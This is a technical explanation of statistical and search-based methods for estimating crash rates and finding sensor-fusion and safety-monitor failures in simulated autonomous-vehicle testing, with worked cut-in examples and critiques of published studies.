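Random sampling from a realistic distribution does estimate the failure rate. If each run fails with a small probability p, N runs produce about Np failures, and this count typically varies by about √(Np). Dividing the variation by the count gives the relative error ε:

ε ≈ 1/√(Np), so N ≈ 1/(pε²).

To estimate a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10%, the number of runs needed, N, is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million. At one minute per run, these would take 190 years on one machine. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula. The zero-failure bound needs only about 3 million runs without a failure to put the rate below one in a million, but it gives an upper limit rather than an estimate.

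### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing scenarios from a distribution that favours danger and then correcting for the bias. Let P(x) be the real probability of scenario x, q(x) its probability in the test, and I(x) equal to 1 if the scenario fails and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

p = Σ I(x) P(x) = Σ I(x) [P(x)/q(x)] q(x).

The second sum is the average of I(x)·P(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The tester can therefore estimate it by drawing n scenarios from q, giving each failure the weight w = P(x)/q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n.

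In the cut-in example, gaps from 10 to 20 m make up 20% of scenarios but contain every crash. Suppose the tester draws 80% of scenarios from this range. These scenarios are then four times as common as under plain sampling, so each crash gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. About 307 of 1,000 runs crash, and the weighted estimate is 307 × 0.25/1,000 = 7.7%, which is the true rate. The relative error is about 5%, compared with 11% for plain sampling with 1,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 5,300 runs to match.

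### A precise estimate that is too low

Now suppose the tester knows about the short-gap crashes but not about the low sun. The tester draws 99% of scenarios from gaps of 10 to 13.3 m, where every run crashes, and 1% from longer gaps. The weights are 0.067 for the short gaps and 93 for the others. A typical set of 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 6.67% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. The true rate is 7.67%, nearly 50 standard errors higher.

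The missing percentage point comes from the crashes that happen only when the sun is low. With this sampling distribution, they occur about once in 9,300 runs, so there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs include none. If one does occur, its weight of 93 raises the estimate to about 16%. The method is correct on average, but nine times out of ten the estimate is too low, and its error bar is tiny because the error calculation uses only the failures that occurred.

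The loss is small here, but on a road where drivers seldom cut in closer than 13.3 m, the missed crashes could make up most of the total. If q is zero in a failure region, no number of runs will correct the estimate. One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the scenarios from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, and every failure region keeps at least a tenth of its real probability.

### Learning where to sample

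An ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to their real likelihood. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. But building this distribution requires knowing p and where the failures are, so practical methods approximate it in stages.

**The cross-entropy method** starts with a batch of ordinary scenarios and keeps the most dangerous few per cent. It refits the sampling distribution to these, weighting each by its likelihood ratio, and draws the next batch from the refitted distribution. After several rounds, failures are common in the batches. The method then draws a fresh set of scenarios and uses it to calculate a weighted estimate of the failure rate.

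**Multilevel splitting** breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. Suppose one run in ten has a margin below a first level, one in ten of those gets below a second, and so on down to a sixth level, which is a crash. The failure rate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The program keeps the runs that pass a level, makes altered copies of them to refill the batch, and counts how many copies pass the next level. If the copies were independent, about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in all, would give a relative error of 10%. In practice, copies resemble the runs they came from, so the method needs more runs. It can also miss a failure region if no surviving run leads there.

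Both methods add up the probability of all the failures they can reach, whereas adaptive stress testing looks only for the likeliest one.

### Rare events on a simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other vehicles around the car under test. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves, and modelled the other drivers with neural networks trained to imitate traffic in public videos of the road. The search could shift the starting conditions and 404 of the network's weights, within limits meant to keep the driving realistic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

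They tested a driving system that relied mainly on lidar and another that used camera images. Runs drawn from the learned distributions were dangerous 2 to 20 times as often as plain runs. The table shows their estimates for the lidar system, in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
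|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method helped most with the rarest events. At 0.20 s, its standard error was no smaller than that of plain sampling. Learning the distribution took 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the final estimate used. For the camera system, learning took only 20,000 runs.

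The cross-entropy estimate is below the one from 1.3 million plain runs at three of the four thresholds, and for the camera system it is below the plain estimate at all four. In two of the eight comparisons, the gap is about two and a half times the combined standard error. The thresholds overlap, so the comparisons aren't independent and chance may explain the pattern, but missing part of a failure region would produce the same pattern.

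The whole experiment took place in simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate, although the method can still find dangerous scenarios when it is not. Their margin was time to collision, measured from the car's centre. This gives sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions, so sideswipes were frequent among the most dangerous runs.

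### Dense reinforcement learning

In traffic, every vehicle makes a new choice at every time step, so the weight of a run is a product over all steps:

w = Π P(manoeuvre | state) / q(manoeuvre | state).

Suppose a nearby driver would cut in with probability 0.001 during a given tenth of a second, and the test raises this to 0.1. To compensate, the weight of any run with that cut-in is multiplied by 0.01. If the test changes the probabilities at hundreds of steps, the product of these factors varies so widely between runs that a few runs dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore let traffic behave naturally most of the time. At critical moments they select one vehicle, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre.

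Such a network is hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning because almost every step of almost every run is irrelevant to a crash. Dense reinforcement learning drops the steps where no available manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and links the remaining steps together. In a simpler experiment, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned to cause more crashes, while a network trained with the same algorithm on all the data made no progress.

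The network's reward depends on how much it lowers the variance of the crash-rate estimate. A network trained only on runs it generates can lower the apparent variance by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability.

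On the two-lane highway, the target was a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach it, or 190 million runs at the measured crash rate. The trained environment needed 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer. On other highway layouts and a simulated German roundabout, it needed 940 to 2,400 times fewer. These figures exclude training, which used 500 processor cores. But the same trained environment also worked for a second driving system, where it needed about 1,000 times fewer runs.

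Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations as a check. The weighted results agreed with the plain results on crash types, severity and near misses, within the precision of the experiment. But the plain runs produced only about 37 crashes, so this check could easily miss a 20% error in the overall crash rate.

Feng and colleagues drove a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving system Autoware, on test tracks among virtual vehicles whose positions were sent to the car by radio. The crash-rate estimate reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. Plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each, over 100,000 times as many. But to make the demonstration practical, they had replaced the driver models based on real data with simpler ones, so the estimated rate describes this simplified traffic rather than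 a public road. The tests show that the method works with a physical car in the loop, but not that the estimated rate is correct, since running 20 million track tests to check it is not feasible.

Their description of the method as unbiased has a similar limit. It means the estimate is correct on average for the simulated traffic. The simulation assumes that each driver's next manoeuvre depends only on the current state, and it varies the vehicles and the road layout but not the weather. If a car reacts late when the sun is low, the estimate could therefore be accurate for the simulated traffic but leave out the crashes this causes.

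### A successor with human error

Driving data contain very few crashes, so a model that imitates the data may also produce the wrong crash rate, even if its everyday driving looks right. To address this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust these probabilities until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the real one.

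The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports that the simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan records. Liu and colleagues tuned the model to crash statistics, which partly explains the agreement.

Liu and colleagues' sampling favours manoeuvres that are plausible and likely to cause a crash. They treat the car under test as a black box and estimate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver in its place. As a result, the sampling may not increase the frequency of situations in which the car would crash but a human would not.

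Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, for about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The software received the true positions of objects, so the estimate excludes perception failures. However, it includes impacts below 5 mph, which human drivers may not report. They also drove a real car on the track among virtual vehicles, but only as a demonstration.

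This system crashed so often that plain sampling could have estimated its crash rate to within 30% in about 10,000 miles, compared with about 10 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the method works for the rare failures it is meant to measure.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, but counting them doesn't give a crash probability, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. Extreme value theory can estimate that probability by fitting a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extending it to the point of collision. The data can come from ordinary driving, even if no crashes were recorded. Near misses from a guided search would first need to be weighted, because the search oversamples dangerous scenarios.

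One version uses every event beyond a chosen threshold. If y is how far an event goes past the threshold, theory suggests that for a high enough threshold

P(y > d) ≈ (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ = 0, this becomes e^(−d/σ). Suppose a fleet records 200 events with a time to collision below 1.5 s in 100,000 km, and they fall 0.2 s below the threshold on average. A crash is an event that falls the full 1.5 s. All three curves in the table match the average.

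| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Share of events that become crashes | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.22 s | 0.001% | 47 million km |
| 0 | 0.20 s | 0.055% | 900,000 km |
| 0.1 | 0.18 s | 0.23% | 210,000 km |

With 200 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data are barely enough to distinguish these curves, even though their estimated crash rates differ by a factor of about 200.

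There is some evidence that the method can work on real roads. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, used a 250,000 km field test and found the estimates reasonable when compared with statistics on rear-end crashes. A test of that length is too short to measure the rate by counting crashes, because at the Michigan rate a driver covers about 540,000 km per crash of any kind. A "reasonable" match for rear-end crashes is weak support for using the method on other types of crash.

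*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the theory to near misses in simulated traffic. It measures accuracy partly by how often the prediction falls within the confidence interval of the actual annual number of crashes. This test is lenient where crashes are few. For a junction with three crashes in a year, the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so predictions of one and eight would both count as correct.

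The choice of margin can change the estimated crash probability even when the runs are identical. In the cut-in with a prompt reaction, the lowest time to collision equals √(margin/3) for margins up to 8.3 m, so a margin of 3 m corresponds to 1 s. If the margins below 3 m fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 0.5 m, the probability of a crash, which is a shortfall of 3 m or more, is e⁻⁶, or about 1 in 400. Measured by time to collision, the same runs fall below the 1 s threshold by 0.094 s on average, and an exponential curve with that mean gives a crash probability of about 1 in 44,000. Letting the curve's shape parameter ξ vary would narrow the gap, but the tester would then have to estimate ξ from limited data.

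Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, also found that the choice of measure significantly affected the conclusions from their data. In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure of closeness to a collision with one based on inevitable collision states, in which no action can prevent a crash, and found the second more robust. This may be because drivers brake or swerve while they still can, so events near impact may follow a different pattern from the milder ones used to fit the curve.

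Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. If a car has driven only with the sun high, its near misses won't show that it takes half a second longer to react when the sun is below 9°.

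## Tests aimed at sensor disagreement and at safety monitors

In the cut-in scenario, the search for the lowest margin ends in crashes at the shortest gap. These crashes are of little use to an engineer working on the camera and radar, or on the warning system that should catch sensor errors. To test a single component, a search needs a score that measures that component's errors.

### How fusion can pick the wrong sensor

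Cars carry several sensors because each has different weaknesses. Radar, for example, works better than a camera in the dark but can miss small moving objects. Sensor fusion combines the sensors' outputs into one description of the surroundings. It may combine the raw data, features extracted from the data, or each sensor's finished estimate of where the other vehicles are.

A common way to combine finished estimates is to give more weight to the more precise one. If the camera puts the vehicle ahead at distance c with standard error σ_c, and the radar puts it at r with standard error σ_r, then

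fused distance = (c/σ_c² + r/σ_r²) / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ_r²).

Suppose the vehicle is 18 m away. The radar reads 18 m with a standard error of 2 m. The camera faces a low sun and reads 30 m, but the software assigns it a standard error of 1 m. The camera then gets 80% of the weight, and the fused distance is 27.6 m. With a more realistic standard error of 8 m, the camera would get 6% of the weight, and the fused distance would be 18.7 m. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so the mistake is in the weighting. A Kalman filter repeats this kind of weighting at every time step and includes its own prediction from the previous step as one of the estimates.

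Other systems use fixed rules. Openpilot is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver stays attentive. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, studied a version that located the vehicle ahead as follows:

1. At low speed with a vehicle close ahead, use the closest radar detection.
2. Otherwise, if the camera software is not at least 50% confident of any vehicle, treat the lane as empty.
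3. Otherwise, use the radar detection that best matches the camera's.
4. If no radar detection matches, use the camera's estimate.

In one simulated run, a cyclist cut in 2.9 m ahead of the car. The radar estimated the distance at 3.9 m. The camera software estimated it at 11.8 m with only 13.5% confidence, so the second rule discarded both estimates and treated the lane as empty. The car kept accelerating and hit the cyclist.

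### A score for bad fusion

Zhong and colleagues built FusED, a search tool that rewards moments when the fused output is wrong even though at least one sensor is right. It does not reward every disagreement between the camera and the radar, because many are harmless when the fusion rule picks the right sensor.

FusED compares each estimate with the simulator's true values. An estimate is wrong if it is off by more than 4 m in distance ahead, 1 m sideways or 2.5 m/s in relative speed. F_fusion is the share of frames, in the 2.5 seconds before a crash, in which the fused estimate is wrong and at least one sensor's estimate is right. FusED then minimises

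score = F_d − F_failure − 2 F_fusion,

where F_d is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the car's minimum stopping distance, and F_failure is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If two crashes have the same F_d, but bad fusion fills 60% of the frames before one and none before the other, their scores differ by 1.2. A search for crashes alone would rank them equally.

The score needs both kinds of term because a fusion rule can misjudge the distance to a vehicle that is too far away to matter. In one of the four settings that Zhong and colleagues tested, F_fusion was about as high in runs without a crash as in crashes caused by fusion. F_fusion was more useful for distinguishing crashes caused by fusion from crashes with other causes, and its values differed significantly between these two groups in all four settings.

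A genetic algorithm searched over 76 parameters, which set the type, speeds and lane changes of six other vehicles, and the lighting and weather. Zhong and colleagues ran it on a straight local road and a curved highway, with openpilot's own rule and with a Kalman-filter method from MathWorks. Each search ran for 10 generations of 50 simulations. The baselines were random sampling and the same genetic algorithm without F_fusion.

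FusED found 23% to 65% more fusion errors (crashes caused by the fusion method) than the better baseline in each setting, so its advantage over random sampling alone was at least as large. Each method was run only three times, so the reported p-value of 0.05 is about the lowest the test can give. It means that every FusED run beat every run of the better baseline, but three runs are too few to estimate the size of the advantage precisely.

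FusED found more than 150 fusion errors. To avoid counting near-copies, Zhong and colleagues divided the road into 30 stretches of about 5 m and recorded the car's average speed band on each. They counted two crashes as distinct if the band differed on any stretch. This removes exact repeats, but the same defect can still be counted as two errors if the car approaches at a slightly different speed.

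The three cases they examined in detail point to specific weaknesses in the rules. In one, a car blocked the lane after a collision. The camera software detected it with 49.9% confidence, just below the threshold, so openpilot treated the lane as empty despite an accurate radar reading. In another, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead, and its estimate matched the radar detection of a vehicle in the next lane. In the third, the MathWorks method ignored an accurate radar reading of a police car because the car was still moving into the lane.

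### Checking that fusion caused the crash

A crash that follows faulty sensor fusion may have another cause. FusED therefore re-runs each crash and, from 2.5 seconds before impact, replaces the fusion rule with one that always uses the sensor estimate closest to the truth. Everything else should stay the same in this counterfactual run. FusED counts the crash as a fusion error if it no longer happens, and otherwise discards it.

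Openpilot and the CARLA simulator normally exchange messages with delays that depend on how busy the computer is, so a crash could disappear just because a message arrived earlier. To keep everything else the same, Zhong and colleagues made the communication synchronous, fixed the time step and set the random seed. They then repeated 100 crashes and 100 safe runs unchanged, and all 200 had the same outcome. By the 3/n rule, the share of runs whose outcome would differ is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

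The replacement rule uses the true positions, which are not available to a real car. The check therefore shows that one of the sensors gave good enough information to avoid the crash, but not that a practical rule could have chosen the right sensor. The check can also miss fusion errors. If neither sensor alone is good enough but a combination of the two would be, the crash will happen again and FusED will discard it.

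The timing of the swap also affects the number of distinct fusion errors. In one comparison, swapping the rule 1.5 seconds before impact gave an average of 48.6, and swapping it 3.5 seconds before gave 58.3. The earlier swap leaves the car more time to brake.

Zhong and colleagues used the findings to improve the MathWorks method, changing it to track vehicles that were moving sideways towards the car's lane. When they repeated 182 distinct fusion errors with the new method, it avoided 137 of them, including 110 of the 130 found with openpilot's own rule. This is better evidence that a realistic rule could have prevented many of the crashes. But they tested the method only on crashes they had already found. A new search might reveal crashes that it causes, or unnecessary braking for vehicles that never enter the lane.

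The results also depend on a radar that Zhong and colleagues built because openpilot's official link to CARLA had none. They gave it the range and angle of a commercial Delphi unit. They also rewrote the MathWorks method to fit openpilot, and acknowledge that their changes could have introduced errors.

### Broken sensors and shared blind spots

FusED varies the traffic and weather but leaves the sensors working. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, 2025) instead presents FADE, a method that models faults in cameras and lidar, injects them into a driving system that uses fusion, and observes how the car behaves in various scenarios. This tests whether fusion protects the car when a sensor fails, which is one of the main reasons for having several sensors.

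Testers can use recorded drives to find where sensors are likely to disagree. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes dataset and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found.

| Distance | Camera only | Lidar only | Total disagreement | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
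| 0–10 m | 10.4% | 13.5% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 70.9% |
| 10–30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 46.2% |
| 30–50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 30.2% |
| Over 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 19.1% |

The detectors disagreed on about a third of objects between 10 and 50 m away. Disagreement also varied by object type: 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A fusion rule that favours lidar at short range could therefore miss small objects in the 10–30 m band, where camera-only detections were most common. A guided search could start in that band.

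Beyond 50 m, disagreement fell to 23%, but only because both detectors missed most objects. A search that rewards disagreement would count this as an improvement. FusED's score has a similar limit, because F_fusion stays at zero when every sensor is wrong. This is reasonable for testing a fusion rule, which can't recover information that no sensor captured, but a test of the whole car must include these cases.

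The percentages would change with a different pair of detectors. They also describe objects in recordings, and many of those objects would not have affected the car's driving.

### Misses, false alarms and late warnings

Openpilot also has a forward collision warning, which Zhong and colleagues left on throughout, but it did not sound for any of the fusion errors they found. The warning is a safety monitor, a component that checks the system while it runs and should warn or intervene before harm occurs. If a monitor takes its distances from the same fused estimate as the driving software, it will make the same mistake.

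A safety monitor can fail in three ways. A miss is a crash without an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have ended safely. A late warning comes before the crash, but too late for anyone to prevent it.

Suppose the car in the cut-in example has a monitor that sounds an alarm if the time to collision is below 1.5 s when the other vehicle pulls in. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the alarm sounds if the gap is below 15 m. The outcomes below use the same distribution of gaps and sun angles as before.

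| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| No alarm | 0.7% | 89.3% |

The monitor misses 8.7% of crashes (0.67/7.67), all of which happen with a low sun and a gap between 15 and 18.3 m. It gives false alarms in 3.2% of safe runs (3.0/92.3). Raising the limit to 18.3 m would remove the misses but triple the false-alarm rate to 9.7%. A monitor that also measured the sun's elevation could avoid both kinds of error.

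A car that keeps stopping because of false alarms is of little use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a perception monitor on both the safety it adds and how it affects the car's performance of its task, and argues that a monitor should intervene only when necessary.

A warning can come too late to help. With a gap of 17 m and a low sun, for example, the car starts braking 1 s after the cut-in and crashes 1 s later. An emergency system with the same brakes needs 8.3 m to remove the closing speed, so it must start braking within 0.87 s of the cut-in. If it takes 0.2 s to respond, the warning must come within 0.67 s of the cut-in, which is at least 1.33 s before the crash. A warning 1.2 s before the crash would change nothing, but it would be recorded as a success in a simple count.

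Zhong and colleagues note that several US states use 2.5 s as the standard reaction time for human drivers, which is longer than this entire run. A warning early enough for automatic braking may therefore be too late for a human driver.

### Searching for a miss

To find a miss, a search needs both a low margin and a low alarm score. For the monitor in the cut-in, let the alarm score be 15 − g, so that it sounds when the score is above zero. The search can then minimise the larger of the two numbers:

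combined score = max(margin, alarm score).

This is negative only if the car crashes and the monitor gives no warning. Both numbers here are in metres, but in general the tester has to put them on comparable scales.

| Gap | Sun | Margin | Alarm score | Combined score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5° | −8.3 | 5 | 5 | Crash with an alarm |
| 14 m | 50° | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | False alarm |
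| 17 m | 5° | −1.3 | −2 | −1.3 | Miss |
| 40 m | 5° | 21.7 | −25 | 21.7 | Safe and silent |

A search that minimises only the margin ends in the first row, where the crash is worst and the monitor is certain to raise an alarm. This is likely with any reasonably good monitor, because it detects the most obvious dangers best. The crashes a monitor misses tend to be less extreme. In this example, their margins lie between −3.3 m and 0, and they make up 0.67% of all scenarios. Random sampling therefore takes 150 tests on average to find one, and 448 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

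When the sun is low, the combined score is lowest at a gap of about 16.7 m, in the middle of the missed crashes, and it guides the search there from any starting gap. Adding the two numbers instead would not work, because the sum is −3.3 at every gap when the sun is low, so a harmless run at 60 m would score as well as a missed crash.

A search that minimises the combined score can still get stuck. With a high sun, the score is lowest at a gap of about 14.2 m. Lowering the sun at that gap causes a crash, but the alarm still sounds, so the score doesn't change. The search has to change the gap and the sun together, or restart from random scenarios. One random start in ten has a low sun, so restarting beats random sampling if each descent takes fewer than about 15 runs.

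*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) uses a safety monitor's errors to guide the search, then retrains the monitor on the results. The paper tests this method on the driving system Apollo in highway and urban scenarios. The monitor reads messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates the risk of a collision within a set number of seconds. The search looks for scenarios in which this estimate is wrong, avoids areas it has already sampled heavily, and adds the new runs to the training data. The cycle repeats until the simulation time runs out.

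Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye's search with uniform random sampling and with a search aimed at violations. With the same budget, EvoEye beat both by up to 13.2 points on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of dangerous moments detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The test used dangerous situations that the monitor had previously missed. Because the score comes from the retrained monitor, it shows that the new runs were useful for training but doesn't measure how many misses each search found per simulation.

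The monitor did much better than earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% of safe frames and measured recall, the share of dangerous frames the monitor flagged. Its recall was 37.8 percentage points higher than the best competitor's in one setting and 29.8 points higher in the other. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, the best competitor must have missed at least 37.8% of dangerous frames in the first setting and 29.8% in the second.

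These rates are per frame, not per crash. A false-alarm rate of 5% means three minutes of alarms in every hour of safe driving, which would be intolerable if each alarm stopped the car. But a monitor that misses half the frames before a crash may still warn of it in time. The median warning times were 4.2 s and 2.8 s. If a driver needs 2.5 s to react, half the warnings in the 2.8 s case leave at most 0.3 s to avoid the crash.

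### Finding where the monitor should step in

A search can also look for the conditions in which a future safety monitor should intervene. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) searched for combinations of traffic situation and object-detector output that bring a car driven by Pylot, an open-source driving system, within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead. The same detector error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Mistaking an animal for a pedestrian, for example, may make no difference if the car stops for either.

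Their search replaces the detector's output with invented detections. It keeps one population of traffic situations and another of detector outputs, and simulates pairs drawn from both. Each situation or output receives the score of the best pair it appears in. In the cut-in, one population might contain gaps and sun angles, and the other outputs such as "vehicle at 30 m" or "no vehicle". This cooperative search splits a 29-parameter problem into one with 7 parameters and one with 22.

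CARLA moves pedestrians at random and similar inputs can lead to different behaviour, so the boundary is not a sharp line. Sharifi and colleagues therefore estimate the share of unsafe runs in the neighbourhood of each test and set the boundary at 10%. The score is the larger of the distances from 10% to the two ends of the confidence interval for this share, divided by 90%. If the interval runs from 6% to 18%, the score is 0.08/0.9 ≈ 0.09. A lower score means the test is more clearly on the boundary.

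They compared the method with random sampling and an ordinary genetic algorithm, running each ten times with 1,300 simulations per run. The table shows the average number of boundary points each method found, counting only points separated from each other by more than 20% of the maximum possible distance.

| Score must be below | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm | Cooperative search |
|---|---|---|---|
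| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

The cooperative search clearly beats the genetic algorithm at the two looser limits, but the scoring puts random sampling at a disadvantage because the confidence interval narrows only as a method runs more tests in the same neighbourhood. With 95% intervals and 10% of the runs unsafe, the score falls below 0.1 only after about 75 runs in one neighbourhood, and below 0.05 after about 240. Random tests spread over 29 parameters rarely have so many neighbours, so they may land on the boundary just as often without being counted.

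Because the outputs are invented, the results do not depend on one detector and remain useful after retraining. But the search may simulate outputs that no real detector would produce. Sharifi and colleagues reply that such cases will never arise on the road and so do no harm in a monitor. They did not build a monitor from the boundary points, so they report no miss or false-alarm rates.

### Using a forecaster to choose tests

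Earlier monitors often looked for unfamiliar input. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained on images from normal driving, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, which SelfOracle treats as a sign of danger. ThirdEye predicts danger using maps of the image areas that the driving network relied on.

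How unfamiliar a condition is can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In the cut-in scenario, a monitor that sounded an alarm whenever the sun was below 9° would give a false alarm in 9% of safe runs and miss 78% of crashes, because most crashes happen at short gaps in ordinary light. Cheng and colleagues raise the related objection that a crash can result from interactions between modules even when no single input looks unusual.

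A predictor can also help a tester choose which moments of a safe run to examine more closely. Foresee, the tool presented in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025), finds near misses in a failure-free run by projecting the paths of nearby road users. It then restarts the simulation a few seconds before each near miss, with a different vehicle model or a change in a nearby vehicle's steering.

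Naziri and Stocco compared three ways of choosing these moments, keeping the rest of the procedure the same: at random, with SelfOracle, and with Foresee's forecaster. They tested two driving networks, InterFuser and TransFuser, with up to four moments per run and 10 s clips. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions.

| Moments chosen | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
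| At random | 32.7 | 20.7 |
| By SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| By Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 |

Foresee found nearly three times as many collisions as random choice on InterFuser. On TransFuser it found only 37% more, an effect size Naziri and Stocco describe as very small. Their headline figure of 128.7% more failures combines the two systems, and most of the gain comes from InterFuser.

Starting a clip at every second of each InterFuser run produced 233 collisions, and Foresee found about 40% as many. But the exhaustive approach took 66.5 hours, compared with 6.4 for Foresee, and because its clips overlapped, some of the extra collisions may be repeats.

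The experiment counts collisions, so it gives no miss or false-alarm rates for Foresee's forecaster as a monitor. A separate analysis by Naziri and Stocco shows that failures are hard to predict. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the encounters that led to failures, using the lowest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed. It missed 14% to 36% of these encounters in four types of scenario and 69% in a fifth. Between 59% and 88% of its failure predictions were wrong. Some failures followed encounters with a very long time to collision, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when that time falls below a fixed limit would have missed them.

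Naziri and Stocco describe their changes to the traffic as small, but Foresee draws the neighbour's steering from the simulator's full range. Some of the collisions may therefore follow a swerve too sudden for any driver to avoid.

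## Which simulated failures are genuine

A search that rewards crashes can find crashes that reveal no weakness in the system under test. Another vehicle may swerve across the car's path too late for any driver to react, as may have happened in some of Foresee's clips. A crash may not recur when the tester reruns the scenario, or the simulator may be wrong. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) also raises the concern that the failing scenarios an algorithm finds may never happen in the real world.

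Engineers want valid failures, those that a competent system could have avoided in a physically plausible scenario. Filters can remove many invalid failures, but a strict filter also removes some failures that reveal real weaknesses.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Humeniuk and colleagues designed Dynasto to look for crashes in which the other vehicle left the car under test enough room. It simulates a two-lane highway with that car and one adversary, a vehicle the program controls. At each step the adversary speeds up, slows down, moves one lane left or right, or carries on as before.

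"Enough room" means a safe distance. When the adversary is ahead in the same lane at speed v_a and the car follows at speed v_c,

safe distance = v_c²/(2b) − v_a²/(2b) + v_c·τ + d.

The first two terms give the difference between the two vehicles' stopping distances if both brake fully at deceleration b, τ is the car's reaction time, and d is a reserve. With b = 5 m/s², τ = 0.2 s and d = 5 m, the distance for the cut-in is 90 − 40 + 6 + 5 = 61 m, as given earlier.

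The validity rules draw on ISO 34502, a standard for evaluating the safety of automated driving with scenarios. It defines 24 critical highway scenarios, 21 of them with two vehicles. Humeniuk and colleagues cover four in which the other vehicle starts the manoeuvre. They wrote the rules in signal temporal logic and apply them to every run that ends in a collision. A crash is invalid if, at any time before the impact, the adversary

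- cut in ahead of the car at less than the safe distance;
- braked ahead of the car in the same lane at less than the safe distance; or
- accelerated behind the car in the same lane.

The first rule excludes crashes that satisfy F[0,T](cut-in and distance < safe distance), where F means "eventually" and T is the time of the collision. All other crashes are valid.

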